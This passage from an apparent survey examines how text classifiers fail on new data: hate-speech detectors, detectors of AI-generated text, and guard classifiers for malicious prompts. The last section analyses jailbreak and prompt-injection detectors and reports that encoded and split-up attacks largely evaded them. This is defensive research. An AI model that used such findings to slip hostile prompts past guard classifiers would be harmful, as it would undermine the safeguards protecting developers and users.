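A decision tree then learns from the source labels which combinations of answers count as hate speech. For the post about Muslims, reasonable answers would include "yes" to whether it targets a protected group and "no" to whether it contains a slur. If the labeling guideline were different, the answers could stay the same and only the tree would need to change.

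The table compares BERT with two language models, each used in two ways. The scores are the average AUROC on the four datasets not used for training.

| Trained on | BERT | Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | Mistral 7B, checklist | Gemma 3 27B, fine-tuned | Gemma 3 27B, checklist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.742 | 0.890 | 0.885 | 0.889 | 0.870 |
| HateXplain | 0.688 | 0.862 | 0.885 | 0.864 | 0.883 |
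| Stormfront | 0.665 | 0.796 | 0.854 | 0.862 | 0.846 |

Both ways of using the larger models beat BERT by a wide margin, but the gap between the two is smaller. When the source was Measuring Hate Speech, fine-tuning beat the checklist for all eight language models in the study. The checklist did better for five of the eight when the source was HateXplain and for three when it was Stormfront. The checklist therefore seems to help mainly when the source is narrow. It also depends on a model that can answer its questions. With a one-billion-parameter Llama trained on HateXplain, the checklist scored 0.569, against 0.788 for fine-tuning.

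The checklist usually did better than asking the same model directly whether a post is hate speech. For Mistral 7B on HateXplain, it raised AUROC from 0.621 to 0.797. But the checklist requires ten calls to the language model per post, and it scored lower than models fine-tuned on the source dataset in nearly every comparison.

Girón and colleagues emphasise relative AUC, which is the target score divided by the source score. The checklist looks much better on this measure, but a classifier can get a high relative AUC by doing badly on its own source. The highest average in the study, 194%, came from a DeBERTa model whose training seems to have failed, since its AUROC was 0.149 on its source and 0.288 elsewhere.

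### Adapting a classifier with few labels

A developer who has unlabelled posts from the target dataset can adapt a classifier to them, and may also pay annotators to label a few. Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026), in *Self-Train, Then Buy*, tested this on the six transfers among the Davidson, HatEval and HateXplain datasets. They labelled target posts with LLaMA-3 8B and trained BERT on the labels that LLaMA gave with high confidence. They simulated buying human labels by revealing those already in the target dataset. For the results in the table, they chose which posts got human labels at random.

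| Method | Human labels from the target | Average AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT trained on the source | 0 | 0.672 |
| BERT retrained on its own confident predictions | 0 | 0.647 |
| BERT trained on LLaMA-3's labels | 0 | 0.861 |
| LLaMA-3 used directly | 0 | 0.874 |
| BERT with human labels only | 200 | 0.765 |
| BERT with LLaMA-3's and human labels | 200 | 0.865 |
| BERT with human labels only | 2,000 | 0.891 |
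| BERT with LLaMA-3's and human labels | 2,000 | 0.899 |

Retraining BERT on its own predictions lowered its average performance, probably because a classifier that relies on a shortcut makes confident mistakes and is then trained to repeat them. Training BERT on LLaMA-3's labels worked far better, and BERT could then handle routine classification at a much lower cost than LLaMA-3 could.

With human labels added, BERT overtook the best method without them after 200 to 800 labels, depending on the transfer. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Shubeli and colleagues picked the best variant for each transfer after seeing the test scores. With 200 labels, the rules for choosing which posts to label differed by less than 0.01 in average score. On transfers to HateXplain, though, labeling the posts LLaMA-3 was least sure about reduced the number of labels needed from 1,200 or 1,600 to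 800.

A weak labeller helps much less. When OLMo-1B replaced LLaMA-3 as the labeller, BERT scored 0.766 without human labels, and once 2,000 human labels were available, OLMo-1B's labels no longer improved the score.

The adapted classifiers could still fail on slightly different data. For the main experiment, Shubeli and colleagues split HatEval's training data into new training and test portions, and the best adapted classifiers scored about 0.87 on the new test portion. On HatEval's official test set, where certain hashtags and terms relate differently to the labels, a BERT classifier adapted in the same way, with two thousand labels, scored 0.66 or 0.68, depending on the source. LLaMA-3 scored 0.76 on the official test set.

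### How much of the drop comes from definitions?

The most direct way to test how much of the drop comes from differing definitions would be to relabel a sample of target posts under the source guideline. If a classifier had an AUROC of 0.87 on its source and 0.69 on the target, and the new labels raised the target score to 0.75, definitions would account for 0.06 of the 0.18 drop, or a third. Touché ran a similar test for arguments by labelling the same tweets under three guidelines.

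However, a classifier may not learn the definition in its dataset's written guidelines. *DefVerify* (2024) compared the definitions behind six hate-speech datasets with the behaviour of models trained on them. For most of the datasets, the models failed to recognise aspects that the definition explicitly mentions. This failure also hurts transfer, but it comes from the examples or the training, so rewriting the definition would not fix it.

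The checklist results give a rough estimate, without new labels, of how much of BERT's drop in transfer comes from differences in how the datasets label content. The language model gives the same ten answers about a post whichever dataset supplies the training labels, so any loss in transfer comes from the decision tree. With Mistral 24B, trees average 0.869 when trained and tested on the same dataset (Measuring Hate Speech, HateXplain or Stormfront) and 0.840 when trained on one and tested on another. BERT's averages are 0.860 and 0.702. By this measure, labeling differences account for about 0.03 of BERT's 0.16 drop, or a fifth.

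This estimate could be wrong in either direction. The ten answers don't record which group a post attacks, so they miss disagreements about which groups count. The tree can also learn sampling quirks unrelated to definitions, such as how often slurs appear in harmless posts.

The adaptation experiment also suggests that the target's definition is a minor part of the problem, since LLaMA-3 reached 0.874 without seeing any of the target's labels. But LLaMA-3 may have seen these public datasets during pretraining. Its prompts asked about offensive as well as hateful language, which suits some datasets better than others. In Shubeli and colleagues' version of the Davidson data, most annotators had rated 69.8% of the "hate" tweets as merely offensive, and only 7.3% of LLaMA-3's confident labels were wrong. On HateXplain, where "hate" required a majority vote for hate speech, 35.2% were wrong,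 and 99% of those errors were harmless posts that LLaMA-3 had labelled hateful. Its AUROC on HateXplain was still 0.877, so much of the disagreement was about how strictly to define hate, and a higher threshold could reduce it.

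## AI-generated text: detectors that are confident and wrong on new domains

Whether a person or a language model wrote a text is usually a matter of fact, unlike whether a post counts as hate speech, which depends on a guideline. Differences in label definitions should therefore cause fewer errors in detectors of AI-generated text, though some datasets count human text polished by a model as machine-written. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) also reports that a classifier trained on the right kind of data can separate human from machine text almost perfectly, even when the texts are one sentence long. Detectors still fail on new data, so the most likely causes are shortcuts and badly placed thresholds.

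### A plain RoBERTa against specialised detectors

New benchmarks for AI-text detection often come with a purpose-built detector. The usual baseline is a classifier that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise GPT-2 text, with no training on the new data. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried a fairer baseline by fine-tuning an ordinary RoBERTa on each benchmark's training data for three epochs and testing it on held-out texts.

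| Benchmark | Texts | Score | Best detector in the benchmark's paper | Fine-tuned RoBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IntelLabs | Peer reviews, five language models | TPR at 0.1% FPR (GPT-4o reviews) | 63.5% | 100% |
| MAGE | Ten kinds of text, 27 models | AUROC | 0.990 | 0.982 |
| FAID | Student theses and paper abstracts, four model families | Accuracy | 95.6% | 93.7% |
| MIRAGE | Five kinds of text, 17 models | AUROC | 0.934 | 0.963 |

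RoBERTa clearly outperforms the rival detectors on two benchmarks and comes within two points of them on the others. The IntelLabs comparison is uneven because the specialised detector learns only a threshold from the training data. On MAGE, the rival detector processes eight times as much of each text. Poor classifier design therefore probably doesn't explain RoBERTa's results on other data.

### The same classifiers on other benchmarks

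Shen and colleagues then tested each RoBERTa on all four benchmarks. Each cell gives the AUROC, followed by the TPR at 1% FPR.

| Trained on | IntelLabs | MAGE | FAID | MIRAGE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IntelLabs | **1.000 / 99.9%** | 0.533 / 3.4% | 0.785 / 34.0% | 0.752 / 26.2% |
| MAGE | 0.931 / 52.9% | **0.982 / 80.1%** | 0.718 / 3.8% | 0.787 / 24.2% |
| FAID | 0.949 / 83.2% | 0.551 / 3.5% | **0.997 / 92.4%** | 0.828 / 37.5% |
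| MIRAGE | 0.995 / 89.1% | 0.605 / 11.9% | 0.920 / 4.2% | **0.976 / 78.4%** |

The detector trained on peer reviews is essentially perfect on other peer reviews but close to guessing on MAGE. At a 1% false positive rate, it catches 3.4% of the machine-generated texts in MAGE, compared with 1% for random guessing.

Every detector does well on the peer reviews, which are all one kind of document, but none of those trained on other datasets does well on MAGE. OpenAI's old classifier does better there, with an AUROC of 0.725, probably because MAGE includes text from models of the GPT-2 era. The detectors themselves are harder to compare because the MAGE and MIRAGE ones use the larger RoBERTa. Even so, the MIRAGE detector has the highest average AUROC on the other benchmarks, despite having only 1,000 training texts.

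In the FAID column, which detector is better depends on the metric. The MIRAGE detector has a much higher AUROC than the IntelLabs detector (0.920 against 0.785), but at a 1% false positive rate it identifies 4.2% of machine texts, while the IntelLabs detector identifies 34%.

### How AUROC can stay high while a threshold fails

In a hypothetical example, a detector scores 100 human and 100 machine texts from a new domain, and its developer flags every text scoring above 0.5, a threshold that worked on the source data. In all three cases below, every machine text scores 0.99.

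| Scores of the human texts | AUROC | Human texts flagged at 0.5 | TPR at 1% FPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 at 0.10, 60 at 0.96 | 1.00 | 60% | 100% |
| 98 at 0.10, 2 at 0.999 | 0.98 | 2% | 0% |
| 40 at 0.10, 60 at 0.99 | 0.70 | 60% | 0% |

In the first row, every machine text still scores higher than every human text, so AUROC is perfect, yet the detector wrongly flags 60 human texts as machine-generated. These errors come entirely from the threshold, and moving it to 0.98 would remove them all.

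In the second row, two human texts score higher than every machine text. This puts only 200 of the 10,000 human–machine pairs in the wrong order, so it barely lowers AUROC. But a 1% false positive rate allows only one false alarm, so the threshold must be above 0.99, where it catches no machine text. This ranking failure is at the top of the scale. The one in the third row is broader, because 60 human texts are tied with the machine texts and no threshold can separate them.

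Detectors with similar AUROCs can perform very differently at a low false positive rate. *WAVEDETECT* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.828 for RADAR and 0.841 for Binoculars, two existing detectors, on one benchmark. At a 0.1% false positive rate, RADAR caught 0.9% of the machine-generated texts and Binoculars caught 36%.

A shortcut can produce the threshold failure in the first row. Suppose that machine texts in the source data were more formal than human ones, and the classifier learned to add 5 to the log-odds of "machine" for formal writing. In a new domain where everyone writes formally, a human text that would otherwise have log-odds of −2 gets 3, and its predicted probability of being machine-written rises from 12% to 95%. A machine text's log-odds rise from 4 to 9, and its probability from 98% to 99.99%. The classifier still ranks the machine text higher, but it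 now labels the human text as machine-written too.

### What RoBERTa does on an unseen domain

To study a change of domain alone, Shen and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on nine of MAGE's ten domains, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this for each domain. The set of generating models stayed the same. AUROC fell from 0.982 on MAGE's ordinary test set to an average of 0.934, and TPR at 1% FPR fell from 0.801 to 0.588. TPR was lowest on BBC news, at 0.274.

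They then pooled 5,000 human and 5,000 machine texts from the ten unseen domains. The detector gave 99.4% of them a probability of at most 0.05 or at least 0.95 of being machine-written, but it classified only 69% of those correctly. It assigned a probability of at least 0.95 to 3,019 of the human texts (60.4%), so nearly all of its confident mistakes were human texts that it called machine-written.

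The 60.4% and the low TPR measure different faults, although Shen and colleagues attribute the low TPR to this overconfidence. TPR at 1% FPR takes its threshold from the target domain's own human texts, so raising every score in a domain without changing their order would not affect it. The 60.4% results from the fixed threshold, as in the first row of the invented example, while TPR fell to 0.588 because RoBERTa ranks texts poorly, especially the highest-scoring ones. RoBERTa has both problems on these domains, so a developer who corrected the threshold would still miss about 40% of machine texts at a 1% false positive rate.

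### One threshold for several domains

In *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox*, Morloher, Reschke and Mady (2026) give the clearest example of a threshold failure. They collected the human articles for a set of HuffPost headlines and had three open models write articles from the same headlines. A RoBERTa classifier trained on a broad collection of web text and machine-generated text had an AUROC of 0.995 on these articles. But at a threshold of 0.5, it caught only 48% of the machine-generated articles while wrongly flagging one of the 1,199 human ones, so the threshold was too high.

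Lowering the threshold would have caused more false positives elsewhere. At the same threshold, the detector flagged 17% of the human-written introductions to Wikipedia articles as AI-generated. Its AUROC there was 0.908, so part of the problem was that it scored some human texts above AI-generated ones, but the threshold also needs to be higher for these introductions and lower for the news.

A second RoBERTa, trained on a narrower collection of ChatGPT answers and rewrites called HC3 PLUS, flagged 43% of the human news articles. Its AUROC was 0.806, so no threshold would have made it a good detector. The first detector's AUROC of 0.995 may overstate how good it is, because the models were prompted to write for a neighbourhood app, while the human articles were national news.

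Detectors can fail on new domains even when their thresholds are set carefully on source data. In *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators*, Mady, Reschke and Schuller (2026) trained BERT and RoBERTa on HC3 PLUS and chose each model's threshold using the dataset's validation data. On question-answering texts from the same source, the two detectors had balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracies on human and machine texts) of 98.3% and 99.5%. The table shows how many human texts each detector wrongly flagged on M4, a benchmark with five kinds of English text.

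| Human texts from | BERT | RoBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | 9.9% | 51.6% |
| WikiHow | 6.6% | 49.2% |
| Reddit | 0.9% | 46.1% |
| arXiv | 41.5% | 0.0% |
| PeerRead (peer reviews) | 0.0% | 0.7% |

RoBERTa and BERT had the same training data but fail on different domains. RoBERTa labels about half of the human-written texts from Wikipedia, WikiHow and Reddit as AI-generated, but none from arXiv, which is BERT's worst domain. Formal writing can't fully explain the false alarms, since the effect of a domain depends on the network.

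A detector's accuracy on new domains can also depend on the random seed. Mady and colleagues trained their best detector, a DeBERTa with extra hand-made features such as readability, five times with different seeds. The share of human texts it classified correctly had a standard deviation of 0.06 points on the source data and 4.6 points on M4. The 100 BERTs in the language-inference experiment showed the same pattern.

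Other detectors' thresholds are also unstable across benchmarks. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) set thresholds for eight detectors so that each flagged at most 5% of human texts on one benchmark. On another benchmark, they flagged between 3.9% and 30.2% of human texts with the same thresholds.

### New domains and new generators

A detector can meet an unfamiliar kind of text, an unfamiliar language model, or both. FAID allows a direct comparison, because its test sets change the two separately. Shen and colleagues' RoBERTa, which here had to distinguish human, machine and jointly written text, had these accuracies:

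| Test set | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Familiar domains and generators | 93.7% |
| New generators (Qwen, Mistral, Gemma) | 92.7% |
| New domain (essays for the IELTS English test) | 72.7% |
| New domain and new generators | 67.7% |

The new generators lowered the score by one point and the new domain lowered it by 21. The comparison covers only one new domain, and exam essays are very different from theses and abstracts, so the ratio could be quite different for other domains.

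In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) reach the same conclusion from a larger set of detectors. They trained five encoders on HC3, which pairs human answers with ChatGPT's, and tested them on answers from five other language models. When the questions came from HC3, RoBERTa had an AUROC between 0.976 and 0.993. On questions from ELI5, a Reddit forum for simple explanations, DeBERTa's AUROC fell to between 0.499 and 0.607, which is close to guessing.

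This is weaker evidence than FAID's. The two figures come from different encoders, and ELECTRA, another of the five, stayed between 0.910 and 0.968 on ELI5. ELI5 also isn't really a new domain, because 69% of the pairs in HC3 come from the same forum. DeBERTa's collapse may be due more to its training run, which lasted one epoch, than to a change of domain.

In a separate test on ELI5, with machine answers from Mistral-7B, the same kind of DeBERTa detector had an AUROC of 0.876 but an accuracy of only 57%. On average, it gave human answers a 0.85 probability of being machine-written. RoBERTa ranked the texts best of the five encoders, with an AUROC of 0.974, but had the second-worst accuracy, at 80%, so a developer choosing by accuracy would have passed it over.

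Detectors can miss more text when it comes from a new generator. Mady and colleagues ran their best detector on fresh answers to the HC3 PLUS questions. It caught 99.6% of the answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash and 82.7% of those from the newer Gemini 3.0 Pro. The Gemini 3.0 Pro set was smaller and deliberately harder, so the newer model may not account for the whole gap.

### What the model was asked to write

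Performance can also drop when the domain and the generator both stay the same. *TSM-BENCH* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of machine-written Wikipedia text. The generic text came from a prompt that asked only for an article on a subject. The task-specific text imitated what editors do with language models, such as writing a paragraph from retrieved sources, summarising an article, or making a biased sentence neutral.

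After fine-tuning on task-specific English text from GPT-4o, mDeBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, averaged 89.7% accuracy across all the English test sets, including generic news articles and reviews. After fine-tuning on generic English text from GPT-4o in any of the domains, it reached at most 73.3% on the task-specific texts.

To see why, Quaremba and colleagues used SHAP, which estimates how much each token contributes to a prediction. The detector trained on generic Wikipedia text relied heavily on formatting marks such as "==" and "#", which set off section headings. These marks distinguish human-written from generated text in the generic data, but an editor who asks a model for one paragraph gets text without headings. The detector trained on task-specific text gave more weight to meaningful words.

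Task-specific text, which the prompts keep close to a human original, is harder to classify, but that doesn't account for the gap. Detectors trained on the right task reached about 90% on English summaries and introductory paragraphs, so those texts contain a usable signal that generic training misses. Task-specific training also has limits. A detector trained only on summaries averaged 72.1% on the other tasks, and one trained only on introductory paragraphs averaged 60.5%. For neutralised single sentences, even a detector trained on that task scored only about 63%.

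### Asymmetric transfer, or an easier test?

*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* found a similar asymmetry between two datasets, PAN and COLING. It used older classifiers with thirty linguistic features instead of a neural encoder. The scores are F1 for the machine-written class.

| Classifier | PAN to PAN | PAN to COLING | COLING to COLING | COLING to PAN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XGBoost | 96.9 | 67.2 | 78.5 | 78.6 |
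| Support vector machine | 97.3 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 78.1 |
| Logistic regression | 95.5 | 76.5 | 75.5 | 82.8 |

Classifiers trained on PAN drop by 19 to 30 points on COLING, while those trained on COLING do at least as well on PAN as on COLING. One explanation is that COLING is more varied, so classifiers trained on it learn more general features. The paper also offers an alternative explanation, that COLING is the harder test.

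Comparing scores on the same test set supports the rival explanation. On COLING, the support vector machine scores about the same whether it was trained on COLING or PAN, and logistic regression does slightly better after training on PAN. On PAN, all three classifiers score 12 to 20 points lower after training on COLING than after training on PAN. By this measure, transfer from COLING to PAN, which looked successful, is worse than transfer from PAN to COLING.

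However, the F1 scores may not show real transfer in either direction. Machine texts make up about 64% of the PAN test set and 63% of the COLING one, so a program that labeled every text machine-written would have an F1 of about 78 on PAN and 77 on COLING. Most of the transferred scores are no better than that. The best classifier on COLING, a random forest trained on COLING, labeled 74% of the human texts in that test set as machine-written.

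That random forest relied most on the number of paragraphs. The machine texts it caught had a median of one paragraph, as did the human texts it wrongly flagged. The human texts it correctly passed had a median of seventeen. Like the heading marks on Wikipedia, this feature reflects how people laid out or collected the texts.

### Pooling benchmarks

A natural response is to train on more kinds of text. Shen and colleagues trained on a mixture of three of their four benchmarks, trying several ways of sampling from it, and tested on the fourth. The table compares the AUROC of the best mixture with that of the best RoBERTa trained on a single benchmark.

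| Tested on | Trained on the same benchmark | Best other single benchmark | Best mixture of the other three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IntelLabs | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| MAGE | 0.982 | 0.605 | 0.610 |
| FAID | 0.997 | 0.920 | 0.828 |
| MIRAGE | 0.976 | 0.828 | 0.868 |

Pooling training sources helped on MIRAGE, hurt on FAID and made almost no difference on the other two datasets. As in the argument-mining comparison, nobody could have identified the best single source without labels from the target, so pooling still offers some protection against a bad choice. But it did not come close to replacing training data from the target. On MAGE, the detector trained on the mixture still scored 0.37 lower than it did in-distribution.

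### Ten labelled examples of each class

Shen and colleagues next assumed that a developer can label ten human and ten machine texts from the new domain. Ordinary fine-tuning on twenty texts would either barely change the model or overfit, so they trained a detector to adapt quickly. They froze RoBERTa-large and added small trainable matrices to its attention layers, a technique called LoRA. This reduced the number of weights to train to about 0.7% of what full fine-tuning requires.

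Training then simulates adapting to a new domain, using a version of model-agnostic meta-learning. Each round picks some source domains. For each domain, it takes three gradient steps from the starting weights on ten labelled examples per class, then measures the loss on other examples from that domain. The gradients of those losses update the starting weights. After 2,000 rounds, three steps from the starting weights tend to produce a good detector. For a new domain, the developer takes three gradient steps in the same way on the twenty labelled texts.

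On the unseen MAGE domains, adaptation raised the mean TPR at 1% FPR from 0.588 to 0.625. It also moved the scores of many human texts towards zero, which helps when the threshold is fixed. But performance got worse on some domains, and on the Reddit explanations TPR fell from 0.662 to 0.484.

Combining the original and adapted detectors worked better. If *p*₁ is the original detector's probability and *p*₂ the adapted one's, the combined score is

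*w* *p*₁ + (1 − *w*) *p*₂, with *w* = 2|*p*₁ − 0.5|.

The original detector gets nearly all the weight when its probability is close to 0 or 1, and none when it is 0.5. Mean TPR rose to 0.690, about halfway back to the in-distribution 0.801, and TPR improved in nine of the ten domains.

The formula gives the most weight to the original detector when that detector is confident, even though it was often confidently wrong. The formula still helps because the adapted detector's scores reorder texts that the original scored similarly. Suppose the original detector gives a human text and a machine text 0.96 each, while the adapted one gives them 0.20 and 0.95. With a weight of 0.92 on the original, the combined scores are 0.90 and 0.96, so the machine text now ranks higher.

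At a threshold of 0.5, the detector would still flag both. Whenever *p*₁ is at least 0.95, the combined score is at least 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, whatever the adapted detector outputs. All 3,019 human texts that RoBERTa confidently classified as machine-written would therefore remain false positives. The combination improves the ranking, but the developer still has to find a new threshold, and it is hard to set one for a 1% false positive rate with ten human texts.

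The size of the improvement is also somewhat uncertain, because Shen and colleagues chose this weighting after comparing several on the same test domains and trained with a single random seed. Mixing the two detectors in fixed proportions never scored above 0.636.

The original detector needed less improvement when Shen and colleagues moved from MAGE to HC3. It already had a mean AUROC of 0.988 and a TPR of 0.896, perhaps because one of MAGE's domains comes from the same Reddit forum as much of HC3. Adaptation alone lowered the TPR to 0.860, and the combination raised it to 0.921. Varying the number of labelled examples from five to fifty per class made almost no difference, which they take as a sign that the benefit comes from the starting weights. But adaptation alone didn't help on HC3, so this test can't show whether more labels would help on a domain where the detector fails badly.

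On FAID, further fine-tuning on the new domain's validation set raised accuracy from 72.7% to 91.5%, but reliable labels are hard to get outside a benchmark. *Hitting a Moving Target* points out that human text from before 2022 is increasingly out of date, and that nobody can be sure a more recent text is human-written. People can also keep editing a machine-generated text until a fixed detector labels it human, so the text a detector is used on next may differ from the domain it was adapted to.

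## Malicious prompts: when recognising the dataset gives away the label

Developers often put a classifier in front of a language model to flag harmful or manipulative inputs. Some of these inputs are plain requests for dangerous content. Others are jailbreaks, which are meant to get around the model's safety training, or prompt injections, which are meant to replace the developer's instructions with someone else's. An injection is indirect when it is in an email, web page or other document the model is processing.

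Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3 on synthetic prompts, about half of them malicious. On a random held-out split, the classifier was 100% accurate with every random seed. Akhi then kept three kinds of attack out of the training data: encoded text, instructions split into parts, and attacks in other languages. Accuracy on a test set that included these attacks was 75.5%. A program that flagged every prompt would have scored 66%, because two thirds of that test set was malicious.

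### Near-copies on both sides of the split

Most of Akhi's prompts combine one of 12 task templates with one of 48 short documents and an inserted instruction. A random split therefore puts near-copies in both the training and test sets. Here, 70.1% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. This overlap, known as leakage, lets a classifier do well on the test by remembering training examples.

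Researchers can measure how much leakage raises accuracy by removing the copies. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) did this for six datasets of malware converted to images. Accuracy fell by 5.3 to 10.5 points on the four datasets with substantial leakage and did not measurably change on the other two. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) prevented leakage between prompts by keeping every paraphrase and altered version of a prompt in the same portion of the data as the original. Their fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3 still had an F1 of 0.988, so a classifier can score high on held-out prompts without having trained on near-copies of them.

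Near-copies also don't explain most of the errors in Akhi's harder test. That test also used new documents, attack wordings and harmless instructions, yet the classifier caught every attack of the two familiar kinds. About nine in ten of the attacks it missed were encoded, and it caught only 18% of the encoded attacks. Using all the training data instead of a quarter of it made no difference. But adding 24 examples of encoded and split attacks raised accuracy from 66.7% to 96.5% on a test restricted to those kinds of attack and harmless prompts.

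Akhi then tried 200 prompts in new encoded and split formats, half of them harmless:

| Prompts | Correct without the 24 examples | Correct with them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encoded, malicious | 23.3% | 96.0% |
| Encoded, harmless | 92.0% | 9.3% |
| Split, malicious | 96.0% | 100.0% |
| Split, harmless | 76.7% | 35.3% |

Overall accuracy fell from 58% to 53% on the encoded prompts and from 86% to 68% on the split ones. The training data contained no harmless prompts in these formats, so the format alone predicted the label, and the classifier learned this new shortcut from the 24 examples.

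Training on harmless examples that look like attacks may reduce false alarms only on similar examples. Shire and Kim's detector flagged 31% of 872 harmless prompts that they selected from public collections for mentioning security, instructions or related subjects. When they added harmless lookalikes to the training data, false alarms nearly disappeared on test prompts written in the same way, but many remained on the prompts from public collections.

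### Datasets with only one label

In the first section's review example, a shop's name gave away the label. *Generalization of NLP Models* (Elangovan, He and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example with signatures in customer emails. Collections of malicious prompts often have an extreme form of this problem, because researchers usually gather attacks and ordinary prompts separately. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combines 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, then merges two that share a format, leaving 17. Six of these contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. The harmless sources include emails from the energy company Enron, and the malicious ones include attempts to make a model reveal a password.

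The published dataset sizes and class shares imply that a program given only each prompt's source dataset would be right 90% of the time if it always chose that dataset's more common label. Ranking prompts by the share of malicious examples in their dataset would give an AUROC of 0.974.

Fomin trained linear classifiers on the activations (internal vectors) of Llama 3.1 8B, a large language model whose weights stayed fixed, rather than fine-tuning an encoder. AUROC was 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on four fifths of the pooled data and tests on the rest, but 0.912 with the leave-one-dataset-out protocol. For three other language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. *False Sense of Security* (2025) also tested activation-based classifiers, and their accuracy of over 98% fell by 15 to 99 points on other data.

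Another linear classifier identified the source dataset with 89.1% accuracy from raw activations and up to 96.6% from a processed version of them, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among the 18 datasets. The activations therefore contain enough information to use the source dataset as a shortcut to the label, but this doesn't prove that the prompt classifiers do so.

Six datasets have official test splits, which allow a comparison of accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar sources:

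| Dataset | Malicious share | Accuracy, same source in training | Accuracy, source left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

Enron is probably a case of the source shortcut. The LLMail dataset has about 10,000 emails, all malicious. Without Enron, most emails in the training data are attacks, so a classifier could learn that looking like an email is a sign of malice.

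But single-class datasets can't be the whole explanation. On the five datasets with a reasonable mix of both classes, the weighted average drop was 12.5 points. A classifier can still learn patterns specific to one of these datasets, such as how its attacks are worded, and "malicious" may also be defined differently across the datasets.

Part of the drop may also come from how Fomin calculated AUROC, which was to pool scores from 17 separately trained classifiers to get 0.912. If one classifier generally gives higher scores than another, the pooled AUROC falls even when each ranks its own test prompts well. The best threshold did vary widely across datasets, from 0.01 to 0.73. But on BIPIA, a dataset of indirect injections, the ranking itself was poor, with an AUROC of only 0.655.

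### Fine-tuned encoders on unseen sources

Fomin also ran two existing detectors on the benchmark, one from ProtectAI and one from deepset. Both are DeBERTa-v3 models fine-tuned to detect prompt injections. The first four rows give the share of attacks caught, and the last gives the share of harmless prompts flagged.

| Prompts | ProtectAI | deepset | Linear classifier, source left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
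| Harmful requests | 0.0% | 99.8% | 67.0% |
| Jailbreaks | 73.6% | 96.6% | 68.0% |
| Indirect injections | 8.0% | over 99.9% | 68.0% |
| Password extraction | 100.0% | 100.0% | 79.0% |
| Harmless prompts (false alarms) | 4.2% | 82.4% | 6.5% |

The two detectors fail in opposite ways. The deepset detector catches nearly every attack because it flags nearly every prompt. Akhi also tested a deepset detector. It made only one mistake on 116 prompts from deepset's dataset, but it flagged 332 of the 418 harmless prompts in Akhi's dataset.

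ProtectAI's score of zero on harmful requests looks like a mismatch in label definitions, since a plain request for dangerous content is not an injection. That mismatch doesn't explain its score of 8.0% on indirect injections. In Akhi's test, version 2 of the detector, the version Fomin used, caught 78.9% of the indirect injections, so success on one dataset is weak evidence of success on another, even for the same kind of attack.

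These detectors came with their own training data and thresholds, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of an unseen source. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues ran a more direct test in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2026), using LoRA to fine-tune DeBERTa-v3 on jailbreak data. When they mixed nine sources and split them at random into training and test sets, its F1 was 0.963. When they trained it on four sources and tested it on the other five, F1 fell to 0.645. In the second test, it caught 48% of the malicious prompts and, judging by its precision, flagged about 19 of the 100 harmless ones. That F1 is hard to interpret because 97% of the test prompts were malicious, so flagging everything would have scored 0.985.

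Some of this drop may again come from differing definitions of a malicious prompt. The unseen sources include AdvBench and HarmBench, which Fomin classes as harmful requests, whereas the training sources are largely jailbreaks. A classifier that has learned to spot attempts to get around safety rules might reasonably label a direct harmful request as safe.

Majhi and colleagues' results for Gemma 2B, a small generative model, also show how leakage can hide a failure. The model had an F1 of 0.795 on the five unseen sources but 0.997 after training on the random mix of all nine. Since 70% of that mix went into training, most of the test prompts were probably in the training data.

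Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, report much better results for unfamiliar attacks. They withheld one type of jailbreak from training at a time, and a fine-tuned BERT caught between 92% and 100% of the withheld type. But one collection supplied all the harmless prompts and 95% of the jailbreaks, so the training and test prompts still came mostly from the same source. The researchers also labelled most jailbreaks by type using classifiers that were just over 80% accurate, so some examples of each withheld type probably stayed in the training data.

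A developer can't avoid the problem by choosing the detector that scores highest on one benchmark. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026), transformer encoders had the best overall results, but the best detector varied by test set, and a simple word-based classifier remained competitive on one of the harder ones.

### Whether shortcuts cause the drop

Fomin tried to identify the shortcuts individually. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses activations as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Here it produced 131,072 features, with an average of 47 active per token. Fomin trained a linear classifier on these features, then retrained it with each dataset left out in turn. If feature *j* has weight *w*ⱼ in the full classifier and *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ without dataset *i*, its retention is

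*r*ⱼ = minᵢ (*w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / *w*ⱼ).

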